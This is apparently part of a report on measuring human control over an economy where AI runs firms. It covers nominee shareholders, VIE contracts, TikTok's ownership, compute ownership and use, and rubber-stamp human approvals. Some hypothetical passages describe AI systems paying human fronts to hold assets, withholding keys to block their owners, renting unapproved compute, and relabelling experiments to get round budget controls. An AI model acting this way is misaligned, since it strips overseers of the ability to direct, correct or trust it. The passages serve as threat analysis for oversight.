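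1. She sets up a Thai company and registers 49 per cent of the shares in her own name and 51 per cent in the names of two Thai employees of an accounting firm.
2. She supplies all the money, perhaps recording the employees' part as a loan to them.
3. The employees sign a private side agreement to pass on their dividends and vote as she tells them.
4. They also sign a form transferring their shares, with the date and the buyer's name left blank. If they cause trouble, she can fill it in and take the shares away.
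5. They give her a power of attorney to vote their shares, and she becomes the director who signs for the company.

The register then lists the company as Thai, although she makes every decision and keeps all the profit. A Thai court would not enforce a side agreement whose purpose is to break the law, so she depends on the blank form, her signing power and the employees' wish to avoid attention.

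Thai officials have trouble telling nominee companies from genuine partnerships. TCIJ's *Thailand to Inspect 12 Provinces Over Suspected Nominee Companies* (2026) reports that 121,096 of the country's 778,457 active companies had both Thai and foreign shareholders in February 2026, and that foreigners held less than half of the shares in about 97 per cent of them, or roughly 117,000 companies. These percentages look the same whether the Thai holders are real investors or nominees. By early 2026 the authorities had prosecuted more than 850 companies, according to Arcibal's *Foreign buyers proceed with caution on Thai luxury villas after loophole closes* (2026). Officials have also named 6,551 foreign entities that may be operating illegally, but these are not a count of nominees, since foreigners held 50 per cent or more on the record, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand intensifies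 crackdown on nominee business networks*.

Since January 2026, Thailand's Department of Business Development, which keeps the company register, has required Thai shareholders in jointly owned companies to submit three months of bank statements to prove that they could afford their shares. According to The Nation Thailand, registrations that the department considers a nominee risk fell by 51 per cent in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. The department also looks for people who hold shares in suspiciously many companies. Before stricter checks began in August, The Nation Thailand reported that the department had found bookkeepers and accounting offices with stakes in more than 2,040 companies that had foreign shareholders. Since April, according to Rajah & Tann's *Regional Round-Up*, companies that register with only Thai directors authorised to sign must submit a further confirmation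 of who invested if they later give a foreigner that power.

The fall in risky registrations may partly reflect people changing their methods. *Weekly Insight #47* (Rattanarojmongkol, 2026) reports that the department has begun to screen companies involving naturalised Thai citizens because it suspects that a Thai passport has become a cheaper way into restricted businesses than a licence. The department flagged 1,932 of 16,504 such companies, or about 12 per cent.

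Nominees themselves can go to prison. Thai law provides for up to three years, and The Nation Thailand's *DBD warns against aiding nominee-linked businesses in Thailand* (2026) notes that Thais who knowingly help count as co-offenders. On 18 November 2026 a Bangkok court convicted the Chinese director and three Thai shareholders of China Railway No.10 (Thailand), a builder linked to the collapsed State Audit Office tower. It sentenced the director to three years and the Thai shareholders to up to four years and nine months. They can appeal.

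### Control by contract

Chinese internet companies use a more open method, the variable interest entity (VIE), which is a company controlled through contracts and not through a majority of its voting shares. Chinese law restricts foreign investment in internet services, but the companies wanted foreign capital. The web portal Sina pioneered the structure for its American listing in 2000, and Alibaba, Tencent and many others followed. It has three main parts:

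- The offshore company, usually registered in the Cayman Islands, sells its shares to investors in New York or Hong Kong.
- The onshore subsidiary is a Chinese company that the offshore company owns entirely, and it often employs the engineers and owns the software.
- The licensed company holds the permits that foreigners may not hold. Its registered shareholders are Chinese citizens, typically the founder and a few colleagues.

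The onshore subsidiary and the licensed company have no shares in each other. A set of contracts connects them:

| Contract | What it moves to the onshore subsidiary |
|---|---|
| Exclusive service agreement | Most of the licensed company's profit, as fees |
| Power of attorney | The registered shareholders' votes |
| Call option | The right to buy their shares, or name a buyer, when the law allows |
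| Share pledge | A claim on their shares if they break the other contracts |
| Loan agreement | Repayment of the money they used to set up the company |

Suppose the licensed company takes in 1,000 a year and makes a profit of 100 before fees. It might pay 95 of that in fees under the service agreement. The registered shareholders own all the shares, but they have signed away nearly all of the profit and all their voting rights.

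Accounting rules treat this arrangement as control. The name "variable interest entity" comes from a rule that American standard-setters wrote in 2003, after the energy company Enron had hidden debts in thinly funded companies that it did not formally own. The rule now requires a company to consolidate another, which means including all its revenue, assets and debts in its own accounts, if the company has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the other's economic performance and stands to gain or lose significantly from the results. The power of attorney satisfies the first condition and the service agreement the second. The offshore company therefore reports the full 1,000 of revenue, though it owns no shares in the business that earned it.

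Foreign investors own shares in the offshore company, which has a claim under the contracts. The Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to SEC on VIE Structures and PRC-linked Broker Dealers* (2026), signed by senators of both parties, warns that the structure gives these investors no right to take part in the operating company's decisions and little protection if it goes bankrupt. The Chinese government could also decide at any time that the contracts break the law. The letter cites a Congressional Research Service finding that two-thirds of Chinese companies listed in the United States use the structure. Caixin (2025) counted 286 Chinese listings there, worth $1.1 trillion, so about 190 of them probably use it.

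China has never clearly approved or banned VIEs. A 2015 draft of its foreign investment law would have judged companies by who actually controlled them, but the law passed in 2019 left this out. Regulators have since become stricter in practice. Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) reports that only 28 of the 470 offshore listings approved since new filing rules took effect in 2023 used VIEs, and that these approvals took 475 days, compared with 252 or 190 days for other structures. The securities regulator denied in March 2026 that it had imposed a ban, but by late April it had approved only one VIE listing that year.

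The AI developer StepFun converted its main operating company into an ordinary domestic one in April to prepare for a listing. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, would find this harder. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, controls 79 per cent of the domestic company, but investors including Alibaba and Tencent put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore one. The domestic register doesn't show these investors or their money.

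### Two cases where a majority was not enough

Yahoo owned about 43 per cent of Alibaba in early 2011, and the Japanese group SoftBank about 30 per cent. Each had a seat on the four-member board. In 2009 and 2010 Alibaba's managers had moved the shares of Alipay, its payment business and most promising asset, to a Chinese company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. VIE contracts still tied Alipay to Alibaba, so Alibaba kept consolidating it in its accounts. In the first quarter of 2011 the managers ended those contracts, arguing that the central bank would not license a payment business under foreign control.

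Yahoo disclosed the loss to its shareholders in May 2011. It said that the transfer and the end of the contracts had happened without the board's knowledge or approval, whereas Alibaba said that the directors had discussed the transfer in July 2009. The parties settled in July 2011. If Alipay was ever sold or listed, Alibaba would receive 37.5 per cent of its value, up to $6 billion, so it would gain nothing from any rise in Alipay's value above $16 billion (6 / 0.375). This cap applied until the parties rewrote the terms in 2014. Yahoo and SoftBank kept all their shares in Alibaba throughout, but those shares did not protect Alibaba's own assets.

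Arm China's shareholders kept ownership of the business but for about 22 months could not enforce a decision to dismiss its chief executive. Arm, a British chip designer owned by SoftBank, sold 51 per cent of its Chinese subsidiary to local investors in 2018. In June 2020 the subsidiary's board voted seven to one to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, with the support of shareholders who together held most of the company. Wu, who also controlled some shares, disputed the dismissal and stayed. He had the company seal, a stamp that binds a Chinese company much as an authorised signature does elsewhere, and the official register still listed him as its legal representative. The new managers needed the seal to change the register, and Wu would not hand it over. Officials in Shenzhen registered a replacement in April 2022.

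Arm China's shareholders eventually enforced their legal right, but Wu, whom they had dismissed, ran the company in the meantime. An AI system that holds a company's passwords and signing keys would be in much the same position. The company's owners could have the votes, the law and a unanimous board on their side and still be unable to pay a supplier without the system's cooperation.

### Who controls TikTok in the United States

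TikTok's American business is a current test of whether transferring shares also transfers control. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese developer, ByteDance, to give up the business or close it. The law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if people or companies from an adversary country own at least 20 per cent of it. It also forbids any continuing "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the American business, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos.

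A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American business in January 2026. According to TechInformed, which cites a memo from TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, its equity divides as follows:

- The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX hold 15 per cent each.
- Other new investors hold 5 per cent.
- Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1 per cent.
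- ByteDance holds 19.9 per cent.

ByteDance's stake is just below the legal threshold. ByteDance and affiliates of its existing investors together hold exactly half, but some of these investors are American, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), and the percentages don't show that they would vote together.

ByteDance kept the recommendation algorithm's intellectual property and licenses it to the joint venture, an arrangement that Caixin (2025) describes as complying with Chinese restrictions on exporting technology. The venture may retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data. Fortune (2026) observes that the deal largely repeats Project Texas, ByteDance's 2023 proposal to store American data in the United States under an independent board. That proposal failed to satisfy politicians, and the new deal differs mainly in who owns the shares.

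*Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, considers whether officials may use TikTok at work. An older law had banned apps provided by any company "owned by" ByteDance. The opinion interprets "owned" as holding a controlling stake, so ByteDance's 19.9 per cent does not count. Its example is Meta, where people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner because of his voting power but would not say that of an investor with a few shares. The government lifted the ban on official devices in August (Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*). Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed the opinion's reading with a headline about "owned" no longer meaning "owned".

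In a lawsuit, two shareholders of TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former ByteDance employee dispute this account, alleging that the separation is a fiction (*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, Ballou, 2026). No court had ruled on these allegations when they filed them in March, and the petitioners have money at stake.

| Matter | The venture's account | The petitioners' allegation |
|---|---|---|
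| Algorithm | The venture retrains and updates it | The venture has too few engineers and relies on ByteDance staff |
| User data | ByteDance staff may not directly access American data | ByteDance staff help write searches and receive aggregated results |
| The app | The venture provides it independently | A ByteDance subsidiary publishes it in the app stores |
| Advertising and online sales | ByteDance's American subsidiaries manage them | The same fact is a forbidden operational relationship |

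The two accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest. ByteDance could still receive aggregated results under a ban on direct access to data, and the two sides agree about who runs the advertising. The government's facts come from a letter by the venture's own general counsel, and the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that its reading of "owned" could be questioned if the facts turned out differently.

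The dispute over the algorithm is the hardest to settle from outside. The right to retrain it gives the venture some control, but how much depends on which parts of the code its engineers can change without help, and on whether they could keep the app running if ByteDance ended the licence. Nobody can determine either from a list of shareholders. TikTok told a court in 2024 that new engineers would need years to learn the source code. A House committee plans to ask TikTok about possible Chinese influence on the algorithm at a public roundtable on 15 December 2026, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026).

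### A human nominee for an AI-run firm

A person could become a nominee for an AI-run firm through fraud or without any deception. In the first case, an AI system that wants to hold assets in a place that forbids it could pay someone to register as owner, sign the papers and pass on the money. In the second, a person buys a company with her own savings, collects the dividends and signs whatever the AI system gives her, until she could no longer run the company or replace the system if she tried. She never agreed to be a nominee, but an analyst can learn little more from her name on the register than from a nominee's.

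Some of Thailand's methods for detecting nominee shareholders would also work for AI-run firms. Officials could look for one person who owns hundreds of unrelated firms, as Thai officials looked for bookkeepers with too many shareholdings. Bank statements would help expose a paid front who never had the money to buy the firm, but not a shareholder who used her own savings, because her investment is real.

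The Thai employees hold shares for a foreign investor, and the registered shareholders of a VIE stand in for an offshore company with human shareholders. In both cases the register shows the wrong nationality, but an analyst who counts the capital as human-held is right. A person paid to hold shares for an AI system, however, may have no human principal, in which case the human-held share is overstated. Investigators who followed the money would then not reach a person, so they would need to treat a trail that ends in the firm's own accounts or in a crypto wallet as a finding, not as a failed search.

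Prison would not deter an AI system as it might a foreign investor. Without legal personhood, the AI system also could not sue a nominee who kept the money. A foreign investor in Thailand can't enforce her side agreement either, but she can fill in the blank transfer and pass the shares to another nominee. An AI system could do the same through another person it paid. But its nominee would hold a legal title that a court would uphold. If she tried to take the firm for herself, the AI system would have to stop her by withholding keys and information, as Wu withheld the seal.

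A nominee who could take over the firm within a week is a stronger safeguard than a genuine owner who could not take over at all, even if the nominee was paid to do nothing.

### What accountants could contribute

Auditors already decide who controls a company without relying on its shares. Under IFRS 10, the international standard on consolidation, they identify the activities that most affect the company's returns, who can currently direct those activities, and who gains or loses from them. The standard treats a manager whom a single party can remove without giving a reason as an agent, and attributes the manager's power to the principal, the party the manager works for.

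The right to remove a manager counts only if its holder could use it in practice. IFRS 10 lists obstacles that auditors should consider, including financial penalties, missing information and a lack of other managers able to do the work, each of which could affect the owner of an AI-run firm. Under the standard, a removal right is also more likely to count if an independent board holds it than if many scattered investors would have to act together. Auditors can conclude that nobody controls a company, whereas an official following the money-laundering rules for registers may have to record a senior manager's name.

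Auditors could not apply the test to AI unchanged. An AI system with no claim on a company's profits would normally look like an agent, because it gains and loses nothing, and the test would then tend to find that the human owner was in control. An indicator of human influence would have to ask the two questions separately: whether a person receives the profits, and whether a person could redirect the main activities or replace the system that runs them. Suppose an analyst examines four AI-run companies, all with human owners on the register:

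| Company | Value | Do people receive the profits? | Could people redirect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain whose owner keeps a second AI system ready | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Software company with an independent board and a tested replacement | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical plant that only its present AI system can run | 20 | Yes | No |
| Trading firm registered to a paid front | 15 | No | No |

The human-held share of their capital is 100 per cent. People receive the profits from 85 per cent of it and could redirect 65 per cent. The 15 per cent that yields them no profits is held by fronts, and the 20 per cent between the other two figures belongs to real owners who have lost control of it. The two problems call for different remedies, since prosecutors can pursue the fronts but have no case against the owner of the chemical plant.

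This would be an indicator of control, not of direction, and an owner who could redirect a company only at ruinous cost might still count. It also involves judgement, since two auditors could disagree about which of a company's activities matter most, as the two sides do about TikTok. If regulators rewarded a high score, a company would also have reason to describe its removal rights generously.

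A test based on documents would also have missed both of the failures above until it was too late. Alibaba consolidated Alipay correctly under the contracts until the quarter in which managers ended them. Arm China's directors had a clear power to dismiss the chief executive, and an auditor who read the company's rules in May 2020 would have had little reason to doubt it. The directors were obstructed because someone else held the company's stamp. To find a similar obstacle in an AI-run firm, an auditor would need a practical test, like the random audit in which recorded owners are asked to make a change themselves.

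## Owning compute and deciding what it runs

An AI system that holds a firm's passwords and signing keys, as Allen Wu held Arm China's seal, still needs chips to run on. Whoever controls the chips could stop the system even if the firm's directors could not. The human-held share of compute therefore seems the most reliable of the three indicators, although several parties besides a chip's owner affect what it runs.

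### From the power supply to the job

Suppose an AI agent at a drug company writes code to test a new way of predicting side effects and submits it as a job. Scheduling software queues the job and picks a machine for it. The company's managers have capped research spending, and the company rents its machines from a cloud operator. The operator leases some of them from another firm, which keeps them in a building with its own power contract.

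| Layer | What it decides | What an analyst could count |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Whether the machines run at all | Sites and power contracts with human-owned holders |
| Chip owner | Who may use the chips, and when to sell them | Chips with human owners |
| Cloud operator | Which customers get access, and on what terms | Capacity run by human-owned operators |
| Tenant | Which organisation's work fills the rented machines | Capacity rented by human-owned organisations |
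| Tenant's leaders | How much goes to research, training and customers | Budgets that a person set |
| Scheduling software | Which job runs next, and on which machine | Priority rules that a person can change |
| AI agent | What the job does | Chip-hours used by jobs that a person started |

One company can appear in several rows. Google owns chips, runs a cloud and employs the researchers who use part of it, while OpenAI appears mostly from the tenant's row onward. The human-held share of compute, as defined here, covers only the row for chip owners.

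Suppose the chips' owner wants them to work on malaria. Her request has to pass through the cloud operator, the tenant, the tenant's leaders, the scheduling software and the agent. If each of the five carries out nine-tenths of what reaches it, only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent of the work will be what she asked for. Any one layer can stop the work without the others' cooperation. The owner, for example, can switch off the chips, although breaking the rental contract may cost her a great deal.

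### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The best public estimates of who owns AI compute come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which converts chips of different makes into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, and adds them up. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip in a cloud company's data centre as the cloud company's, whoever rents it. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

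Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers use. The table compares those figures with ownership, in millions of H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Company | Owned | Used by its leading AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | No estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | No estimate |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | No estimate |
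| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Most of what it used | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.2 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the first counts chips sold and the second counts chips in operation, but the difference in ranking is far too large for that to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic rank near the bottom as owners but first and third as users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that cloud partners own virtually all the compute the two companies use.

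Google is the largest owner by a wide margin, but its laboratory, Google DeepMind, may not be the largest user. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models take about 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other half, so DeepMind's part of the whole is

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46.

Google had roughly 3.4 million H100 equivalents in operation, 46 per cent of which is about 1.6 million. The true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and OpenAI's from about 1.25 to 2.2 million, so OpenAI's lead is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of what Google owns, 4.25 to 5.85 million, has a proportionally much narrower range because chip sales can be traced through company accounts, while decisions inside a company mostly cannot.

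The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, less than two-fifths of the world's working total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at about 16 million. Much of the rest goes to choosing advertisements and social media posts, or to running models from smaller developers. The laboratories' share may grow quickly, though, even if the ownership figures stay the same. If OpenAI and Anthropic use a fifth of the total and their share grows by a third each year, they will use two-fifths in about two and a half years and around four-fifths in five.

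Rented compute can also be resold. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and resells it to its own customers. One such company, CoreWeave, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in early 2026 from a single customer and 20 per cent from another, and Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. It may be harder for an owner in that position to drop a major customer than for the customer to leave.

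AI companies also rent compute from their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which holds about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceXAI still owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic now decides what runs there.

Sometimes even the developer using the compute cannot fully direct it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research, and that whether it is counted could change the estimates for the two developers by 10 to 25 per cent.

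An AI system does not need to own chips to use millions of them. OpenAI became one of the world's largest users of compute while owning almost none. A firm that no person directed could also rent its compute, and the human-held share would stay at 100 per cent as long as the owners were human. To notice such a firm, analysts would have to track who rents compute as well as who owns it.

### Renting across borders

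The United States barred the export of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but TechSpot explains that operators in permitted countries could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. An earlier framework would have treated this as a violation, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Renting from foreign-owned data centres then became a central way for Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, to use the chips legally. Ownership data attribute these chips to the foreign operator, although a Chinese company decides what they run.

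On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, announced a rule to close this gap in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centres anywhere that use the controlled chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. Operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the chip research firm of that name.

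SemiAnalysis had already tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. The American government neither owned nor rented the chips, but it changed who could use them. This is influence in the sense used here, though a count of holdings would not include it. It is mainly the power to prevent things from happening. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond by training their models at home and running them for customers abroad, so the rule may move the work without ending it.

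The data on China are also incomplete. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Epoch AI's ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, compared with about 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

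Chinese models also run on American chips without any Chinese tenant. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it would not stop an American company from running a Chinese model that anyone can download. The owner, cloud operator and tenant can then all be American, but the tenant's choice of model still determines whose system does the work.

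### How laboratories divide their compute

A laboratory's leaders decide how much compute goes to developing models and how much to serving customers. The public has only rough figures for this split, mostly from press reports that Epoch AI has collected.

| Laboratory and year | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion (69%) | $1.8 billion (31%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
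| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |

Epoch AI explains that the Anthropic figures come from the company's projections near the end of the year and from its reported profit margin. The amounts have since grown much larger. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

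Customers have a good deal of influence over the compute that serves them, though they own none of it. If people stopped asking for help with code and asked about gardening, the same chips would be generating gardening answers within minutes. But if most requests came from AI agents instead of people, the split of compute between research and customers could stay the same while people's wishes affected much less of the work.

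Compute use in research is harder to observe. Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the released model, was a small part of research spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest pays for experiments, so the people or systems that choose the experiments direct a large part of a laboratory's compute.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled for compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests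 for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise exactly, the promised compute would soon have become a small share of its fleet. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s in use at the end of 2023, and 20 per cent of that is roughly 21,000, which was 1.2 per cent of its fleet two years later. The promise may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would raise the figure, but OpenAI announced no amount or schedule that an outsider could check.

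People made every decision in this case, so human influence as a whole did not fall. The alignment team lost influence to OpenAI's leaders, who had other uses for the chips. But the case shows that a recorded budget can be a poor guide to how compute is used. An analyst who relied on OpenAI's signed public commitment to count a fifth of its compute as directed towards alignment would have been wrong.

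### What AI already decides

AI has begun to take part in scheduling. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs and automatic tests select the best ones. One of its tasks was to reduce wasted capacity in Google's data centres. For example, if a machine has 10 processors and 40 gigabytes of memory free, and every waiting job needs 2 processors and 20 gigabytes, two jobs use up the memory and leave 6 processors idle.

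AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for matching jobs to machines, using a simulator that replayed Google's past workloads. It produced a rule a few lines long that favours machines where a job would use up processors and memory in similar proportions. Google deployed the rule across its data centres and found that it recovered 0.7 per cent of their computing resources on average.

Human influence probably rose a little here, because people still decide which jobs matter and now get slightly more done. The rule decides only where a job runs. Google's engineers could also read the rule, which is partly why they preferred it to one learned by a neural network, and they could quickly remove it. A scheduler that also set the priorities between projects, by a method nobody could read, would probably reduce human influence even if the same people owned the chips.

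AI has a larger role when it chooses experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI models choose them as well as people do. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting data for training a model. The model under test acted as the researcher, describing experiments and interpreting results, while the same AI programmer wrote the code for every participant. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall.

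Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per task, working under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. The best expert attempt at each task was the standard. If that expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model had a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

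The models did less well in other respects. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component new to the literature. In the attempts they reviewed, the best human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, whereas one leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check for such variation. When the scoring method was hidden on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell to roughly half or less of their former values, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

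People in the study chose the problem, the measure of success and the budget, so TasteVal does not test whether AI would choose good problems. Other evidence suggests that models are weaker at that. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those published by a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. This judgement is also hard to score. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with its verdicts only about 77 per cent of the time.

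In TasteVal, people gave less direction but probably had more influence, because they could have changed the task and the model would have pursued the new one with less compute than an expert. The study's audit found no rule-breaking in the final submissions of the four leading models it names, though Jaffe and Sherburn think this was partly because they had designed the tasks to prevent it. Human influence would fall if the experiments changed the goal, for instance by drawing money towards projects that proved easy to improve.

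The multiplier also makes shares of compute harder to interpret. Suppose people who choose their own experiments hold 90 per cent of research compute, and AI systems with goals of their own hold 10 per cent and are 2.3 times as efficient. The AI systems then do

10 × 2.3 / (10 × 2.3 + 90) ≈ 20 per cent

of the effective research. If their multiplier doubled every three months for a year, it would reach about 37, and they would do about 80 per cent. One year is a long way to extend a trend from eight small tasks, and people could cancel the advantage by using equally good AI that was faithful to them. But if they did not, a human-held share of 90 per cent would be seriously misleading.

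### Agents that start nine jobs in ten

People could own all of a laboratory's chips but direct very little of the work those chips do. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips, all owned by people, which run for 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its managers assign 360,000 chip-hours to customers, 288,000 to product research and 72,000 to safety research. AI agents start 9,000 of the 10,000 jobs the laboratory runs that month.

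Suppose people own 100 per cent of the compute and start 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs it runs, or 10 per cent. Neither percentage measures how much compute those 1,000 jobs use. They might use 30 per cent of the chip-hours if they include the big training runs. Counting chip-hours is better than counting jobs, because agents can split one experiment into a hundred jobs.

The budget still limits agents to 720,000 chip-hours, and they cannot continue next month unless the managers renew the allocation. The managers also decide how much each purpose gets, as long as the agents report truthfully what their jobs are for. These controls work only if the agents have no other source of compute, because an agent that could earn money and rent chips elsewhere would have a second, unapproved budget.

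To measure the managers' influence, suppose they change their minds and double the budget for safety research to 144,000 chip-hours. With honest agents, safety research grows by 72,000 chip-hours. If the agents instead relabel some product experiments as safety research, the records may look the same:

| | Honest agents | Agents that relabel half the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Human-held share of compute | 100% | 100% |
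| Jobs that agents start | 90% | 90% |
| Safety research on the record | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Actual safety research | 144,000 | 108,000 |
| Part of the intended change that happened | 100% | 50% |

Agents might also weaken the budget without being dishonest. Suppose that in product research, where results are easy to score, they choose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as an expert, but in safety research, where results are harder to score, they only match the expert. Under the original budget, safety gets 20 per cent of the research chip-hours (72,000 of 360,000) but only 72 / (288 × 2.3 + 72) ≈ 10 per cent of the effective research. To restore safety to a fifth of the effective research, the managers would have to raise its share of the chip-hours to about 37 per cent. They could do that easily if they knew about the difference, but an uninformed owner in Aghion and Tirole's model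 would keep approving 20 per cent.

People can direct AI work by budgeting compute carefully, much as they might judge a programming agent's whole plan instead of each command. A budget no longer gives them that control if nobody checks what the chip-hours produced.

### How far to trust compute as an indicator

Compute is easier to count than capital in general. Chips are physical, a few companies make them, and large data centres draw so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in early 2026, and reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. An analyst can start from those companies' sales, whereas a figure for all capital requires valuing every shop, farm and patent.

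Stead and Hobbs also say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute. In the table above, these companies own about 55 per cent of some 20 million H100 equivalents sold, and it takes all five of the largest owners to pass two-thirds. So even the compute share, the easiest of the three shares to count, varies with the definition of control. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, and some data centres that it credits to one company partly belong to outside investors or serve as security for loans.

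Concentration also makes it easier to stop a dangerous system, because a few chip owners, or a government with authority over them, could cut it off sooner than millions of shareholders could agree to do so. Suppliers could act more slowly by withholding new chips. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If that growth rate continued, a company with 10 per cent of the total that got no new chips for a year would fall to a little over 3 per cent, even if it kept all its existing chips.

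But the power to stop has limits. A customer cut off by one compute provider may find another, and a copy of a model on another company's chips will keep running. Switching off a cloud data centre also cuts off everyone else who uses it, including hospitals and banks, so an owner may hesitate too long in a dangerous situation. And an owner who can only threaten to switch everything off cannot ask for small changes to the result.

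An estimate of human control over compute would therefore need to record separately whether people could stop a data centre's work and whether they could redirect it. Inspectors could test stopping by checking whether staff can cut the power or revoke access without help from the AI system that runs there. To test redirection, they could order a company to move 5 per cent of its chip-hours to another purpose, then read a sample of the jobs a month later to see whether the work itself had changed or only its label.

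## Human office-holders who approve what AI decides

An order to shut down a data centre or move its chips to other work is valid only if whoever gives it has the legal power to do so. The law reserves much of that power for humans. Ministers sign regulations, legislators vote on bills and judges pass sentence. In many American states, a doctor must review an insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds.

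The human-held share of these positions will probably stay near 100 per cent even if AI takes over the work, because the law usually allows only people to hold them. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 officials who can each grant or refuse a claim. It then installs an AI system to assess every claim and keeps ten officials to approve the results. People still hold all of the offices, even though the number of officials has fallen by 99 per cent. A headcount would capture that fall, but not how carefully the ten officials review what they approve.

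### A doctor's signature at 1.2 seconds

At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, doctors signed more than 300,000 claim refusals in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported this in 2023, using internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for each procedure. A computer flagged claims that did not match the list, and a doctor signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 in ten seconds.

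One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours' work. For requests to approve treatment in advance, which are a different kind of case, Cigna's internal dashboards allowed four minutes each, according to a later report republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP. At that pace, the same number of claims would take one person about four years.

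Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment of routine claims. It also denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed the system, told ProPublica neither doctors nor nurses reviewed these claims.

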